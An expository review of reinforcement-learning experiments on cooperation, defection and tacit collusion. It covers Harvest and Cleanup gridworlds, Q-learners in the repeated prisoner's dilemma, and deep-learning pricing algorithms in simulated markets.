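Wolfpack and Gathering also differ in which behaviour is harder to learn, which a payoff matrix doesn't capture. In Wolfpack, a wolf can hunt alone without paying attention to its partner, but hunting together takes coordination. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while paying little attention to its rival, but defecting requires good aim. Accordingly, larger networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.

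### Collapse and recovery in a shared orchard

Apples in Gathering grow back whatever the players do. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, made regrowth depend on how many apples the players leave. In each step, an empty spot has a 10 percent chance of regrowing its apple if more than four apples remain within two squares, 5 percent if three or four remain, and 1 percent if one or two remain. If none remain, nothing grows there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. An apple picked from a full patch therefore takes about 10 steps to grow back, while one picked from a nearly bare patch takes about 100.

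Leaving an apple unpicked can benefit a player who is alone but not one who shares the map with many others. Suppose that leaving one apple leads to six more later. A lone player gets all six, but if twelve players share them equally, each gets half an apple, which is less than the one the player passed up.

The learners were again deep Q-networks. A single learner, alone on a small map, came close to the best possible sustainable harvest. Groups did not. Perolat and colleagues describe three stages:

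- For about the first 900 episodes, the players wander, pick what they come across and learn to head for dense patches. They see no use for the beam and stop firing it. Apples stay plentiful.
- The players then become too good at harvesting. At the worst point, they strip the map about halfway through each episode and collect less than half as many apples as they did when they moved at random.
- From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovers, and it ends slightly above its level before the collapse.

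The recovery came from players shooting one another with the beam, which removes anyone it hits for 25 steps. When apples became scarce, the players discovered that they could use it to keep rivals away from the last ones, and they gradually began firing when apples were more plentiful too. With several players out of the game at any moment, the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the players ended up harvesting much less sustainably. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses the same kind of game, also attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors, not to voluntary restraint.

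In another experiment, only one of the twelve players had the beam. That player took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably. It collected more apples than the other eleven, who mostly stripped the rest of the map.

Whether this counts as cooperation depends on the measure. The players defect more and more if we measure the amount of firing, as Leibo and colleagues did, but become more cooperative if we measure the state of the apples. The recovery refutes any claim that independent learners must end in permanent collapse. But the success is modest, because after thousands of episodes the group harvested about as much as it had when it had barely started to learn. The players also never learned to preserve the apples without firing at each other, which would be the closest parallel to two firms keeping their prices high.

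### Cleanup and Harvest

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) changed the beam so that it took points from players instead of removing them from the map. The player who was hit lost 50 points and the shooter lost 1. Players could still punish each other, but they could no longer slow the harvesting of apples by removing rivals.

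Five players took part in each of two games. Harvest uses the same rule as the orchard above, with slower regrowth: 5 percent per step with three or more apples nearby, 2 percent with two, 0.5 percent with one, and zero with none. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field watered by a river that gradually fills with waste. Waste slows the apples' growth, and above a certain level they stop growing. The river starts each episode just past that level. Cleaning earns no points, and a player has to leave the field to do it. Each player therefore does best to eat apples while others clean, but if nobody cleans, no apples grow.

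The learners used an actor-critic method called A3C. Like other policy gradient methods, it directly adjusts the probabilities of actions to raise reward. The learners did not reach a good outcome for the group in either game. Hughes and colleagues then added a penalty to each learner's reward for earning more or less than the others. With the penalty for earning more, two out of five players consistently cleaned the river in Cleanup. With the penalty for earning less, a single player that fined overharvesters was enough to make Harvest sustainable, although the group lost a great deal to fines.

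Those learners could see the others' rewards, so they are not independent in the sense used here. But they used the same algorithm in the same games, so the plain learners' failure was not due to the task being too hard for the algorithm.

### Newer learners in the same games

More recent experiments mostly use PPO, another policy gradient method. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran it in nine games, including versions of Harvest and Cleanup. In one condition each agent received only its own reward, and in another every agent received the group's total. They also tried three mixtures of the two, and in the middle one an agent gained half as much from another agent's reward as from its own. The table gives the average return in each condition.

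| Game | What cooperating means | Own reward only | Common reward | Best of all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Leaving the other player's coins alone | 39 | 164 | 164 |
| Harvest, open map | Leaving apples to regrow | 67 | 420 | 420 |
| Harvest, rooms with one entrance | Same | 71 | 338 | 338 |
| Harvest, rooms with two entrances | Same | 69 | 342 | 342 |
| Clean Up | Cleaning the river | 0 | 970 | 1,780 |
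| Coop Mining | Mining gold together instead of iron alone | 446 | 726 | 741 |
| Mushrooms | Eating the kinds that reward the others | 232 | 398 | 415 |
| Gift Refinement | Giving away tokens, which triples them | 105 | 505 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma Arena | Collecting "cooperate" tokens | 144 | 227 | 260 |

In six of the nine games, selfish agents, which received only their own reward, earned less than a quarter of what the same algorithm earned with a common reward. In the other three they earned about 60 percent as much, so they were far from defecting completely. Guo and colleagues also measured cooperative behaviour directly. In Coop Mining, selfish agents scored 298 on the measure of gold mined, compared with 522 for agents with a common reward. In Gift Refinement, selfish agents gave each other almost nothing.

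The difference may come from how soon the rules reward cooperation. When two to four agents mine gold within three steps of each other, each gets 8 points, compared with 1 point for iron. An agent that helps is therefore rewarded almost at once, as in Wolfpack. In the gift-giving game, a giver benefits only if another agent later gives something back, and the selfish agents did not learn to cooperate.

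Guo and colleagues trained agents both with one shared neural network and with separate ones. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, ran PPO agents that shared nothing and got similar results. Seven agents in Harvest collected a total of 211 apples per episode, give or take 2 across eight training runs. The average apple was eaten at step 46 of 1,000, so the agents stripped the map almost immediately and then had nothing left to collect. Agents whose rewards also depended on what the others earned collected 744. In a two-player version of Cleanup, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) likewise reports that purely selfish actor-critic agents did worst.

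In Clean Up, though, the five plain agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained collected 248 apples, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 198. Some cleaning must have taken place, and far more in some runs than in others. In the version that Guo and colleagues used, the return was zero. Both results can fairly be called failures, but they are much less uniform than those in Harvest.

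A high total doesn't always mean mutual cooperation either. In Clean Up, the most productive group of agents in Mohamed and colleagues' paper collected 1,530 apples, but the two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning and the poorest ate nothing. In Harvest, one group of agents that valued each other's rewards collected 657 apples, but a single agent took about 560 of them. Under plain PPO, each agent got about 30. Most of the group was therefore worse off than under plain PPO, whereas cooperation in a social dilemma is meant to leave everyone better off.

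### Defection or failure to learn?

Calvano and colleagues could check whether their pricing algorithms had reached an equilibrium, because each firm's final strategy fits in a small table. Researchers can rarely do this in a gridworld. Leibo and colleagues note that equilibria take more computation to find there, and Hughes and colleagues consider it infeasible to work out cooperating and defecting policies analytically. Without this check, a low return could mean that each learner is playing its best reply to the others' selfishness, or that the learners have missed a strategy that would have raised their own returns.

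Perolat and colleagues came closest to finding an equilibrium. They compared two policies, firing the beam and not firing it, using a Schelling diagram, which plots what a player earns from each policy against how many other players choose each. After 3,000 episodes of training, players who fired earned more than those who didn't, however many others fired. The equilibrium is therefore for everyone to fire, although the group would earn most if seven players didn't. This is evidence that firing is a rational choice. But the diagram compares only two trained policies out of an enormous number, and a third might do better than both.

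There is good indirect evidence that overharvesting is defection, not a failure to learn restraint. Perolat and colleagues found that a learner alone on a map learns to leave apples to regrow, so restraint is not too hard for the algorithm. In the open Harvest map, switching to a common reward raised the return from 67 to 420, so agents there could also learn restraint when the reward favored it.

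Other results suggest that the agents also have trouble learning. Mohamed and colleagues included a control that only rescales each agent's own reward. Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is best for it, so rescaling should make no difference to perfectly rational agents. In Harvest, it raised the total from 211 to 302 (plus or minus 64), and the average apple was eaten at step 108 instead of step 46. That closes only about a sixth of the gap to 744, but at least this part of the poor result comes from how the agents learn and not from their incentives.

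Clean Up is even more doubtful. With a common reward, the agents have no conflict of interest, yet in experiments by Guo and colleagues they earned only 970, compared with 1,780 under the halfway mixture. Guo and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, the problem of working out which of an agent's own actions earned a reward. If every agent receives everything the group earns, its own contribution is hard to pick out. Hughes and colleagues similarly found that their penalties for unequal earnings helped only when they arrived at the right moment, and that delaying them removed the benefit. They conclude that learners have trouble connecting their current actions with the harm those actions do them much later.

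Even a return of zero in Clean Up doesn't show whether the agents reached an equilibrium. If one agent could make apples grow by cleaning the river alone, it could gain by cleaning and then eating. But in the version by Guo and colleagues, apples grew only if at least three agents cooperated. An agent that cleaned alone might well have earned nothing too, in which case total neglect of the river would be an equilibrium, even though it is bad for everyone.

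Harvest is therefore the better example to compare with the pricing results. In Clean Up, selfishness and difficulty in learning both lower the return, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects. Neither game has an equivalent of the profit gain Δ, because that scale needs a known competitive outcome and a known joint maximum as its endpoints. The return under a common reward is a poor substitute for the maximum, as the 1,780 in Clean Up shows.

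### How the designers chose their games

If researchers keep the games in which plain learners fail and drop the others, a long record of failure is weak evidence about gridworlds in general. The designers mostly describe a different aim: making sure that the game contains a dilemma. Perolat and colleagues drew their main map so that one player could not deplete its resources but several together easily could. Guo and colleagues set the rates at which gold and iron reappear in Coop Mining to guarantee a conflict between selfish and cooperative choices. This is a legitimate aim, and pricing games also contain a dilemma by design.

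Guo and colleagues' check for a dilemma is more of a problem. They use agents trained on their own reward as defectors and agents trained on a common reward as cooperators, and a game qualifies only if a group of cooperators earns more than a group of defectors. If the selfish agents had learned to cooperate fully, the two groups would have earned about the same, and the game would have failed the check. So a game in which independent learners do well can't easily qualify as a social dilemma, and any independent learner that does well counts as a defector by definition.

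Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the rules to force each kind of behaviour. In Harvest, they stopped some players from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they took away some players' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning. Their diagrams therefore show that both games are dilemmas, whether or not plain learners fail in them.

Later researchers had another reason to return to these two games, since a remedy for failed cooperation can only be shown to work where cooperation fails. Mohamed and colleagues, for example, introduce their games by noting that independent learners fail to cooperate in them, and then test a remedy. The many papers reporting failure in Harvest and Cleanup therefore add less evidence than their number suggests. Leibo and colleagues' sweep over scarcity and removal time is less open to this objection,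 because it included peaceful settings as well as violent ones.

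## How can two Q-learners leave mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma?

The repeated prisoner's dilemma contains little besides the temptation to defect that pricing games and gridworlds share. Its Q-table has only 8 cells, so we can follow a Q-learner's estimates update by update. A player that cooperates alone does worse, which makes it hard to explain how two learners that start out defecting could leave mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a learner playing against a copy of itself can do so. Its estimate of the value of defecting falls until it is lower than the estimate for cooperating, an action the learner has not yet tested.

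### Strategies that can last

The last round has four possible outcomes: both cooperated (CC), both defected (DD), only the learner cooperated (CD) or only the learner defected (DC). A strategy is stable if, when both players use it, the resulting Q-values are highest for the actions it chooses. Among strategies that both players share, only always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov are stable, the same three that den Boer and colleagues found in their two-price market. The table also includes lose-shift, which is not stable but which learners can pass through on their way out of mutual defection.

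| Last round | Always defect | Grim trigger | Pavlov | Lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| DD | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| CD or DC | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |

Always defect is stable at every discount factor, but Pavlov needs some patience. Write T for the temptation payoff, R for the payoff from mutual cooperation and P for the payoff from mutual defection. Suppose the partner plays Pavlov and both players cooperated last round. A player who cooperates earns R now and R in the next round. A player who defects earns T now and P in the next round, when both defect, and after that both cooperate again. The two paths differ only in these two rounds, so cooperating is better if

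R + γR > T + γP, which means γ > (T − R)/(R − P)

With the payoffs 3, 4, 1 and 0, γ must exceed 1/2. The comparison after DD is the same, because the partner cooperates then too. After CD or DC the partner defects, so defecting pays more at once and also brings cooperation back a round sooner. (Bertrand and colleagues print the condition a second time with T − P on top. That fraction is always greater than 1, so no discount factor could satisfy it, and it must be a misprint.)

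Grim trigger needs only γ ≥ 1/3 because its punishment never ends, while Pavlov's lasts a single round. But accidents undermine grim trigger, as they do in the pricing game. Suppose each player moves at random one time in ten and so departs from its strategy one time in twenty. Two grim-trigger players then stop cooperating about once in 10 rounds and resume only when both cooperate by accident, about once in 400, so they would spend roughly 2.5 percent of their time in cooperation. Two Pavlov players lose only a couple of rounds to each accident. For this reason, Barfuss and Meylahn count only Pavlov as robust cooperation in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2023).

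Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is missing from the list. When one of two tit-for-tat players defects alone, the victim can retaliate or cooperate. If the victim retaliates, the two exploit each other in turn, and the victim earns 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. If the victim cooperates, both go back to earning 3 every round. A player deciding whether to defect after mutual cooperation faces the same choice between alternating and steady payoffs. Tit-for-tat leads to the alternating payoffs in the first case and the steady ones in the second, so it can't be the best choice in both unless γ is exactly 1/3, when the two are worth the same.

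### Ten rounds from defection to cooperation

Bertrand and colleagues study a version in which both players choose their actions from one shared Q-table. The table initially prescribes defection in every state, both players have just defected, and neither explores at first.

A small example shows the whole process. The payoffs are 3, 4, 1 and 0, the discount factor is 0.6, and the learning rate is 0.5, which is much higher than usual to keep the example short. Each learner's starting estimates are 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting after DD, and 6 for cooperating and 8 for defecting after CC. In the first round both defect and earn 1, so the estimate for defecting after DD becomes 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.6 × 5) = 4.5. Later rounds use the same update rule.

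| Round | State | Both players | Estimate that changes | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DD | Defect | Defecting after DD | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | DD | Defect | Defecting after DD | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 3 | DD | Defect | Defecting after DD | 4.1 | 3.78 |
| 4 | DD | Cooperate | Cooperating after DD | 4 | 5.9 |
| 5 | CC | Defect | Defecting after CC | 8 | 6.27 |
| 6 | DD | Cooperate | Cooperating after DD | 5.9 | 6.33 |
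| 7 | CC | Defect | Defecting after CC | 6.27 | 5.53 |
| 8 | DD | Cooperate | Cooperating after DD | 6.33 | 6.47 |
| 9 | CC | Cooperate | Cooperating after CC | 6 | 6.3 |
| 10 | CC | Cooperate | Cooperating after CC | 6.3 | 6.54 |

Mutual defection forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so in rounds 1 to 3 the estimate for defecting falls from 5 toward 2.5. The estimate for cooperating stays at 4 because neither player cooperates. Once the estimate for defecting drops below 4, both players cooperate after a round of mutual defection.

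They still defect after CC, so they are now playing lose-shift, and mutual cooperation alternates with mutual defection. This alternation is worth about 4.4 when it starts with a round of defection. The estimate for defecting after CC falls from 8 towards that value, and in round 7 it drops below the estimate for cooperating, which is 6. From then on, the greedy policy is Pavlov. The estimate for cooperating keeps rising towards the value of permanent cooperation, 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5, while the estimate for defecting stays at 5.53.

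At both turning points, the learner switches to cooperation because the value of cooperating started high enough. Computer scientists call such starting values optimistic. The theorem sets out how high they must be, which for these payoffs means:

- Cooperating after DD must start above 2.5, since the estimate for defecting never falls below that.
- Cooperating after DD must also start below 4.375, the exact value of alternating, and cooperating after CC must start above it. Cooperating after CC must also start above defecting after DD.
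- Cooperating after CC must start below 7.5, so that its estimate rises once both players cooperate.

In one run that met none of these conditions, Bertrand and colleagues found that the learner kept defecting. In another that met only the first, it switched back and forth between always defect and lose-shift.

### What the two copies never try

The payoffs 4 and 0 never occur in the ten rounds because, without exploration, two players with the same table always make the same move when they start from the same state, so neither ever defects on a cooperator. The learner compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and never observes the payoff from exploiting its partner. If the temptation payoff were 5, every number in the table would stay the same, but Pavlov would then require γ greater than 1, and a player that defected alone would come out ahead. The rule of defecting after CD or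 DC, which makes Pavlov a punishing strategy, also comes entirely from the starting values.

This makes the second theorem of Bertrand and colleagues, which allows exploration, much more important than the first. They define ε as the chance of taking the lower-rated action, so their ε = 0.1 corresponds to a random move one time in five. A player now sometimes defects alone and collects the temptation payoff T. A single update can change an estimate by at most α(T − S)/(1 − γ), where S is the payoff for cooperating alone, so if such accidents are rare enough, the estimates still cross in the same order as before. For small enough α and ε, the learner therefore reaches a cooperative strategy with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. However, the theorem's cooperative strategies include lose-shift, and two lose-shift players defect every other round.

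Bertrand and colleagues varied α and ε in simulations, with optimistic starting values and 100 runs of 2,000 rounds for each combination. Cooperation was likely when both were small, and there was none at ε = 0.2. They attribute the failure at 0.2 to Pavlov no longer being stable, but their equations and payoffs imply that it remains stable up to about ε = 0.26. At 0.2, the learner should still value cooperating after mutual cooperation more than defecting, but only by about 0.12. With α at 0.1, one accidental defection by the partner lowers the estimate for cooperating by about 0.19, which is more than that margin. So cooperation more likely fails because noise repeatedly pushes the learner away from Pavlov, which is only just stable there.

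Those payoffs also make cooperation unusually easy. Each player gets 3.6 from mutual cooperation and 2 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3.8 and a lone cooperator 1.8. Defecting gains a player only 0.2 in any round, whereas mutual cooperation gives each player 1.6 more than mutual defection. With these payoffs and no exploration, Pavlov is stable for any γ above 1/8, and the simulations used 0.6. When Bertrand and colleagues varied the payoffs, they stayed close to these values, and cooperation came sooner when its payoff was higher.

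### Where optimistic values come from

A programmer can set the starting values in a table directly, but the starting estimates of a deep Q-network depend on random weights. Bertrand and colleagues suggest training the learner against a random player first. This teaches it to defect, but it also makes its estimates optimistic, because a random player cooperates half the time. With the payoffs 3, 4, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.6, a learner facing a random partner values defecting at 6.25 and cooperating at 5.25, while mutual defection is worth only 2.5. These values break the theorem's conditions, since 5.25 is above 4.375. But when the ten-round calculation is repeated with them, the learner still reaches Pavlov, after only six rounds, so the conditions are sufficient for cooperation but not necessary.

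Bertrand and colleagues tried this with a small neural network. They trained it against a random player for 500 or 600 iterations (the paper gives both figures) and then against itself, while ε fell from 0.5 to 0.01. In the five runs they show, the network went from always defecting to Pavlov, but by a different route from the one in the theorem. It learned to cooperate first after rounds in which one player had defected alone, then after DD, then after CC. It did not complete the Pavlov strategy until around iteration 6,000, when it started to defect after one-sided defections.

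The pricing algorithms of Calvano and colleagues also started from the profits they would earn against a random rival. In their representative setting, those starting values can't have mattered much, because they made up only about 3 percent of a cell's final estimate even if the firm visited that cell only through random exploration. But both firms kept pricing partly at random for a very long time, which may have had much the same effect as pre-training.

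In one variation, Calvano and colleagues gave every cell of each firm's Q-table the same large starting value and switched off random exploration. Any price a firm charged then earned less than expected, so the firm lowered its estimate for that price and tried another. The firms searched systematically in this way and learned to collude almost perfectly. The theorem on the prisoner's dilemma doesn't cover this case, because it rules out starting values above the value of permanent cooperation.

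The two cases probably have in common that the players were identical. The two firms had the same costs, demand and starting values, and both broke ties by choosing the lowest price. Nothing in the market was random, so they presumably charged the same price as each other in every round. If so, neither firm ever learned what undercutting earns. They compared only equal prices, and the most profitable of these is close to the monopoly price. Near-perfect collusion in this run is therefore no evidence that the firms had learned to punish price cuts.

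### Two learners with separate tables

Bertrand and colleagues name self-play as the main limitation of their proof, and the ten-round example shows why. Both players start cooperating in the same round because they share a table. If each had its own table, one would usually start first, earn 0 for cooperating alone, and lower its estimate for cooperating, quite possibly to below its estimate for defecting.

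Barfuss and Meylahn studied two learners, each with its own table. In their main example, the payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.5 for defecting against a cooperator and −0.2 for cooperating against a defector, so Pavlov is again stable above γ = 1/2 when there is no exploration. Their algorithm, expected SARSA, is closely related to Q-learning, but it values the next state by the average value of the learner's actions there, including exploratory ones, instead of by the value of the best action.

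In the first setting, each learner knew exactly how every action would perform against the other's current strategy, so luck played no part in learning. When learners also switched straight to the best reply, at most 1.6 percent of starting points led to Pavlov, whatever the payoffs. When they moved their estimates only part of the way at each step, the share rose to between 40 and 50 percent, provided α and ε were both below about 0.1. So even with perfect information, separate learners failed to reach robust cooperation from at least half of the starting points.

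Barfuss and Meylahn then reintroduced chance by having each learner keep its strategy fixed for a few thousand rounds, estimate the value of its actions from the outcomes, and update its strategy. The share of pairs playing Pavlov rose to over 80 percent, and for many settings it came close to 100. Learners with worse information therefore cooperated more in this game.

Barfuss and Meylahn hypothesize that noise can push a pair out of any strategy, but less easily out of Pavlov than out of the others, though they say that a proper theory of the noise is lacking. The share of pairs in Pavlov rose steadily during the runs, while the shares in always defect and grim trigger first rose and then fell. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) takes up the idea for separate Q-learners with the same one-round memory. It derives a boundary that predicts cooperation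 from the points at which the learners' estimates do not change on average.

This kind of cooperation took about 100,000 rounds to emerge when the learners learned in batches and about a million when they updated after every round, though both kinds of learner cooperated almost always in the end. Exploration also has to be moderate, because a rate of 0.3 led to little cooperation and a rate of 0.03 slowed learning.

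### Cooperation without any memory

Two Q-learners can leave mutual defection even if they don't remember the last round and so can't punish defection. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies Q-learners that each keep only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. With an exploration rate of 0.1 and optimistic starting values, these learners cooperated most of the time when the payoff from cooperation was high enough, although defecting earns more in every round.

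The two learners' play moved in irregular cycles. While both cooperate, each occasionally defects at random and earns the temptation payoff, so the estimate for defecting rises until one of them switches. The other now does badly by cooperating and soon switches too. Once both defect, the estimate for defecting drops quickly. The estimate for cooperating still reflects the time when both cooperated, because neither player now cooperates often enough to change it much. Both players therefore return to cooperation at nearly the same moment, before either has learned how badly cooperation does against a defector. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The players' moves are synchronised as in self-play, but by shared experience rather than a shared table.

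They also calculated how much exploration it takes to break the cycle. For two learners with the same starting values, in a game where the gain from defecting is the same whatever the other player does, cooperation can last only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

where g, between 1 and 2, measures how much cooperation pays. The payoffs 3, 4, 1 and 0 are equivalent to g = 1.5, which gives a threshold of about 0.42. For the milder dilemma that Bertrand and colleagues used, g is 1.8 and the threshold is about 0.67. Typical exploration rates are far below either figure. The proof needs identical starting values, but in simulations without them the learners cooperated for about the share of time that the theory predicts.

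Two Q-learners can leave mutual defection because each updates its estimates of the two actions' values at very different speeds. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the cooperation disappears if both estimates change equally fast, for example because the learner works out after each round what the other action would have earned. In their example, two firms with no costs can each charge 2 or 0.5. Each earns 1 if both charge the high price and 0.625 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 1.25 and its rival earns 0. Suppose both have just switched to the low price. A firm that updates only its estimate for the price it charged still values the high price at about 1, so it soon goes back. A firm that updates both estimates learns that the high price would have earned 0, so it stays with the low one.

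Banchio and Mantegazza regard spontaneous coupling as a form of collusion because, from the outside, it looks the same as a cartel that punishes cheating but can't observe it perfectly. It doesn't count as collusion under the stricter definition, which requires punishment. Bertrand and colleagues dismiss this half-cooperative state as an artifact of learning without memory.

It also seems to conflict with Calvano and colleagues' finding that firms without memory earned little more than competitive profits. Those firms explored heavily at first, which may explain the difference. In Banchio and Mantegazza's model, learners can settle only on mutual defection while exploration is above the threshold, and mutual defection remains stable when exploration later falls. Learners that explore heavily at first would therefore settle on defection and stay there, while learners that start out optimistic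 and explore little would enter the cooperative cycle.

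## Does the learning algorithm, and not the game, explain the difference?

The best-known pricing results come from tabular Q-learning, while most recent gridworld experiments use PPO. When several researchers changed the learning algorithm but kept the market the same, prices changed a great deal. In the logit market that Calvano and colleagues used, average profit gains range from about 0 to 85 percent depending on the algorithm. But PPO alone has produced gains near both ends of that range, and the first gridworld experiment also used a form of Q-learning.

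### Three learners in three markets

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared tabular Q-learning, a deep Q-network (DQN) and PPO. Two separate learners of the same type chose from 15 prices after seeing both prices from the last round. The first of the three markets was the logit market. In the second, the products were identical, so the cheaper firm got every customer. They also cost nothing to make, so the competitive price was 0. The monopoly price was 0.5. The third market was the same as the second, except that neither firm could serve more than 60 percent of all potential customers. The table gives the approximate profit gain Δ over the last 10,000 rounds.

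| Market | Tabular Q-learning | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit demand | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Identical products | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| Identical products, limited capacity | 50% | 30% | 34% |

The deep learners may have been even more competitive than these figures suggest, because they could have earned all the profits in this table without cooperating. With 15 evenly spaced prices from 0 to 1, the lowest positive price is about 0.07. If both firms charge it, Δ is 27 percent, and neither gains by cutting its price, since the only lower price is zero. With limited capacity, even 0.14 is an equilibrium of a single round, with a Δ of 49 percent, because a firm that undercuts can't serve all the customers it attracts. In the logit market, the spacing of the allowed prices can produce 12 percent by itself, which is roughly what the DQNs earned.

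The Q-learners' 60 percent in the logit market is lower than the 70 to 90 percent that Calvano and colleagues found, but it is easier to interpret than the Q-learners' 50 percent in the other two markets. Deng and colleagues report that prices in those two markets clustered near the monopoly price, yet two firms that both charge close to the monopoly price should share nearly the whole monopoly profit.

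Deng and colleagues also paired each deep learner with a trained Q-learner whose table no longer updated. In the logit market, the Q-learner kept its price at about 1.8 while the DQN settled near 1.6. At those prices, the DQN earns about 0.36 a round, which is more than half of the joint monopoly profit. The Q-learner earns about 0.22, slightly less than it would under competition.

This is some evidence against the view that Q-learners keep prices high by punishing cuts, since a firm that reliably punished them would not have stayed at 1.8. In their main test, Calvano and colleagues forced a cut of only one round, whereas the DQN had 100,000 rounds to look for states in which a fixed opponent fails to respond. A Q-learner that was still updating might eventually have reacted. But the result suggests that these Q-tables fail to punish cuts in some states, and that a better learner can find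 those states.

Deng and colleagues attribute the deep learners' competition to how each algorithm uses its experience. A tabular Q-learner updates from the latest round at once, so a pair can quickly settle on a profitable pattern. A DQN stores past rounds and trains on random samples of them (experience replay), which mixes recent rounds with older ones and makes it harder for a pair to settle on a pattern. PPO limits the size of each change to its policy. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes all of these features together. The Q-learners also trained for 1,000,000 rounds and the deep learners for 100,000.

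### Deep learners that keep prices high

Two later papers found deep learners that do hold prices above the competitive level in the logit market. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, which trains two networks. The critic estimates the value of each price, and the actor turns last round's prices into a probability distribution over new ones. The learner has to keep a certain average amount of randomness in its pricing, instead of charging a random price every so often. It can learn to vary its price little where the best choice is clear and more where it isn't.

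Over 100 runs, profit gains ranged from 10 to 60 percent. The mean was about 30 percent, below the 40 percent that Frick gives as the benchmark for uniform pricing, which apparently means drawing prices at random from the allowed range.

Frick then froze the networks, switched off the randomness and forced one firm to make the most profitable one-round price cut. The cut didn't pay in 36 percent of these tests, compared with over 95 percent for Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners. Even the 36 percent isn't clear evidence of punishment, because the share was 41 percent after only 10,000 rounds. Prices were still close to competitive then, so a firm had almost nothing to gain from a cut whether or not its rival responded.

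Frick's agents still had little to gain from cutting their price at the end of training. If both firms charge about 1.56, which gives a Δ of 30 percent, the best possible cut raises a firm's profit in that round by about 1 percent. At 1.75, where Δ is 82 percent, it raises profit by about 8 percent. So Frick's agents had much less to gain than the Q-learners did, and even a slight response from the rival could make a cut unprofitable.

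Still, in the runs that passed the test, the firms did punish price cuts. After a cut, both firms charged low prices, then raised them together in small steps back to the old level. In one run that Frick maps in detail, the firms recover from small cuts, but after larger ones they settle near the competitive price instead. In about a fifth of the runs where cutting was profitable, the firms also punished the cut, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

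The other paper, *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2026), used DQNs again. The average price over 100 runs was 1.646, 38 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. If both firms charged that price, Δ would be about 57 percent. Banerjee then forced one firm to change its price and keep it there for five rounds. When that firm cut its price by two steps on the price grid, the other cut by 0.73 of a step on average, and after a two-step increase, the other raised its price by 1.27 steps. A forced cut of three steps from a high price was unprofitable.

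Part of this behaviour is built into the design. Banerjee's learners can only set a price by choosing one of six moves relative to the rival's current price, from four steps below it to three steps above. A learner that always chose "match" would follow every cut and every rise in full without having learned anything about punishment. The responses Banerjee measured are weaker than full matching, so their direction is little evidence of what the learners learned. They did have to learn to keep prices high, because they could have undercut each other every round instead.

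| | Deng and colleagues | Frick | Banerjee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | DQN; PPO | Soft actor-critic | DQN |
| Choice each round | One of 15 prices | Any price in the same range | One of six moves relative to the rival's price |
| Memory | Last round's two prices | Last round's two prices | Both price levels, plus the direction and duration of the rival's recent price movement, from eight rounds |
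| Objective | Discounted profit in the text, average profit in the printed DQN procedure | Average profit, without discounting | Discounted profit, γ = 0.95 |
| Exploration | DQN: random price with probability ε; PPO: a policy that stays partly random | Randomness that varies with the state | ε falls from 0.90 towards 0.01 |
| Training | 100,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
| Δ in the logit market | 10%; 0% | 30% | About 57%, from the average price |

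Experience replay can't be what keeps deep learners competitive, because Frick and Banerjee both used it, each storing 100,000 rounds. Memory doesn't distinguish Deng and colleagues' learners from Frick's either, since both saw exactly the same information. Memory might matter for Banerjee's learners, which could tell a rival that had just cut its price from one that had been charging a low price for a while. An objective without discounting gives losses from a future price war as much weight as today's profit, which should favour high prices. But the DQN procedure that Deng and colleagues print has no discounting either, and their DQNs competed.

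The remaining candidates are exploration and the form of the choice, and no experiment here isolates them. The results for PPO suggest that small details matter a lot. Deng and colleagues' PPO agents priced at the competitive level. Frick reports in a footnote that PPO passed a profit gain of 80 percent within about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever the rival did. This is not collusion in the strict sense, but the same algorithm in the same market still produced nearly opposite outcomes. It is therefore too simple to say that PPO competes or that Q-learning colludes.

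### Learning from prices not charged

Learners also differ in whether they learn about the actions they didn't take. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, tested this with two versions of a Q-learner. One updates only the estimate for the price it charged. The other also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and updates all its estimates.

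In this market, the products are identical, each costs 2 to make, and customers pay up to 10. At first, the firms had no memory and placed no value on future profits (γ = 0), so nothing could deter a price cut. Firms that learned only from the price they charged still reached a median price of 8.34. Those that learned from every price reached 2.13, a competitive price, in all 100 runs, after only about 105 rounds.

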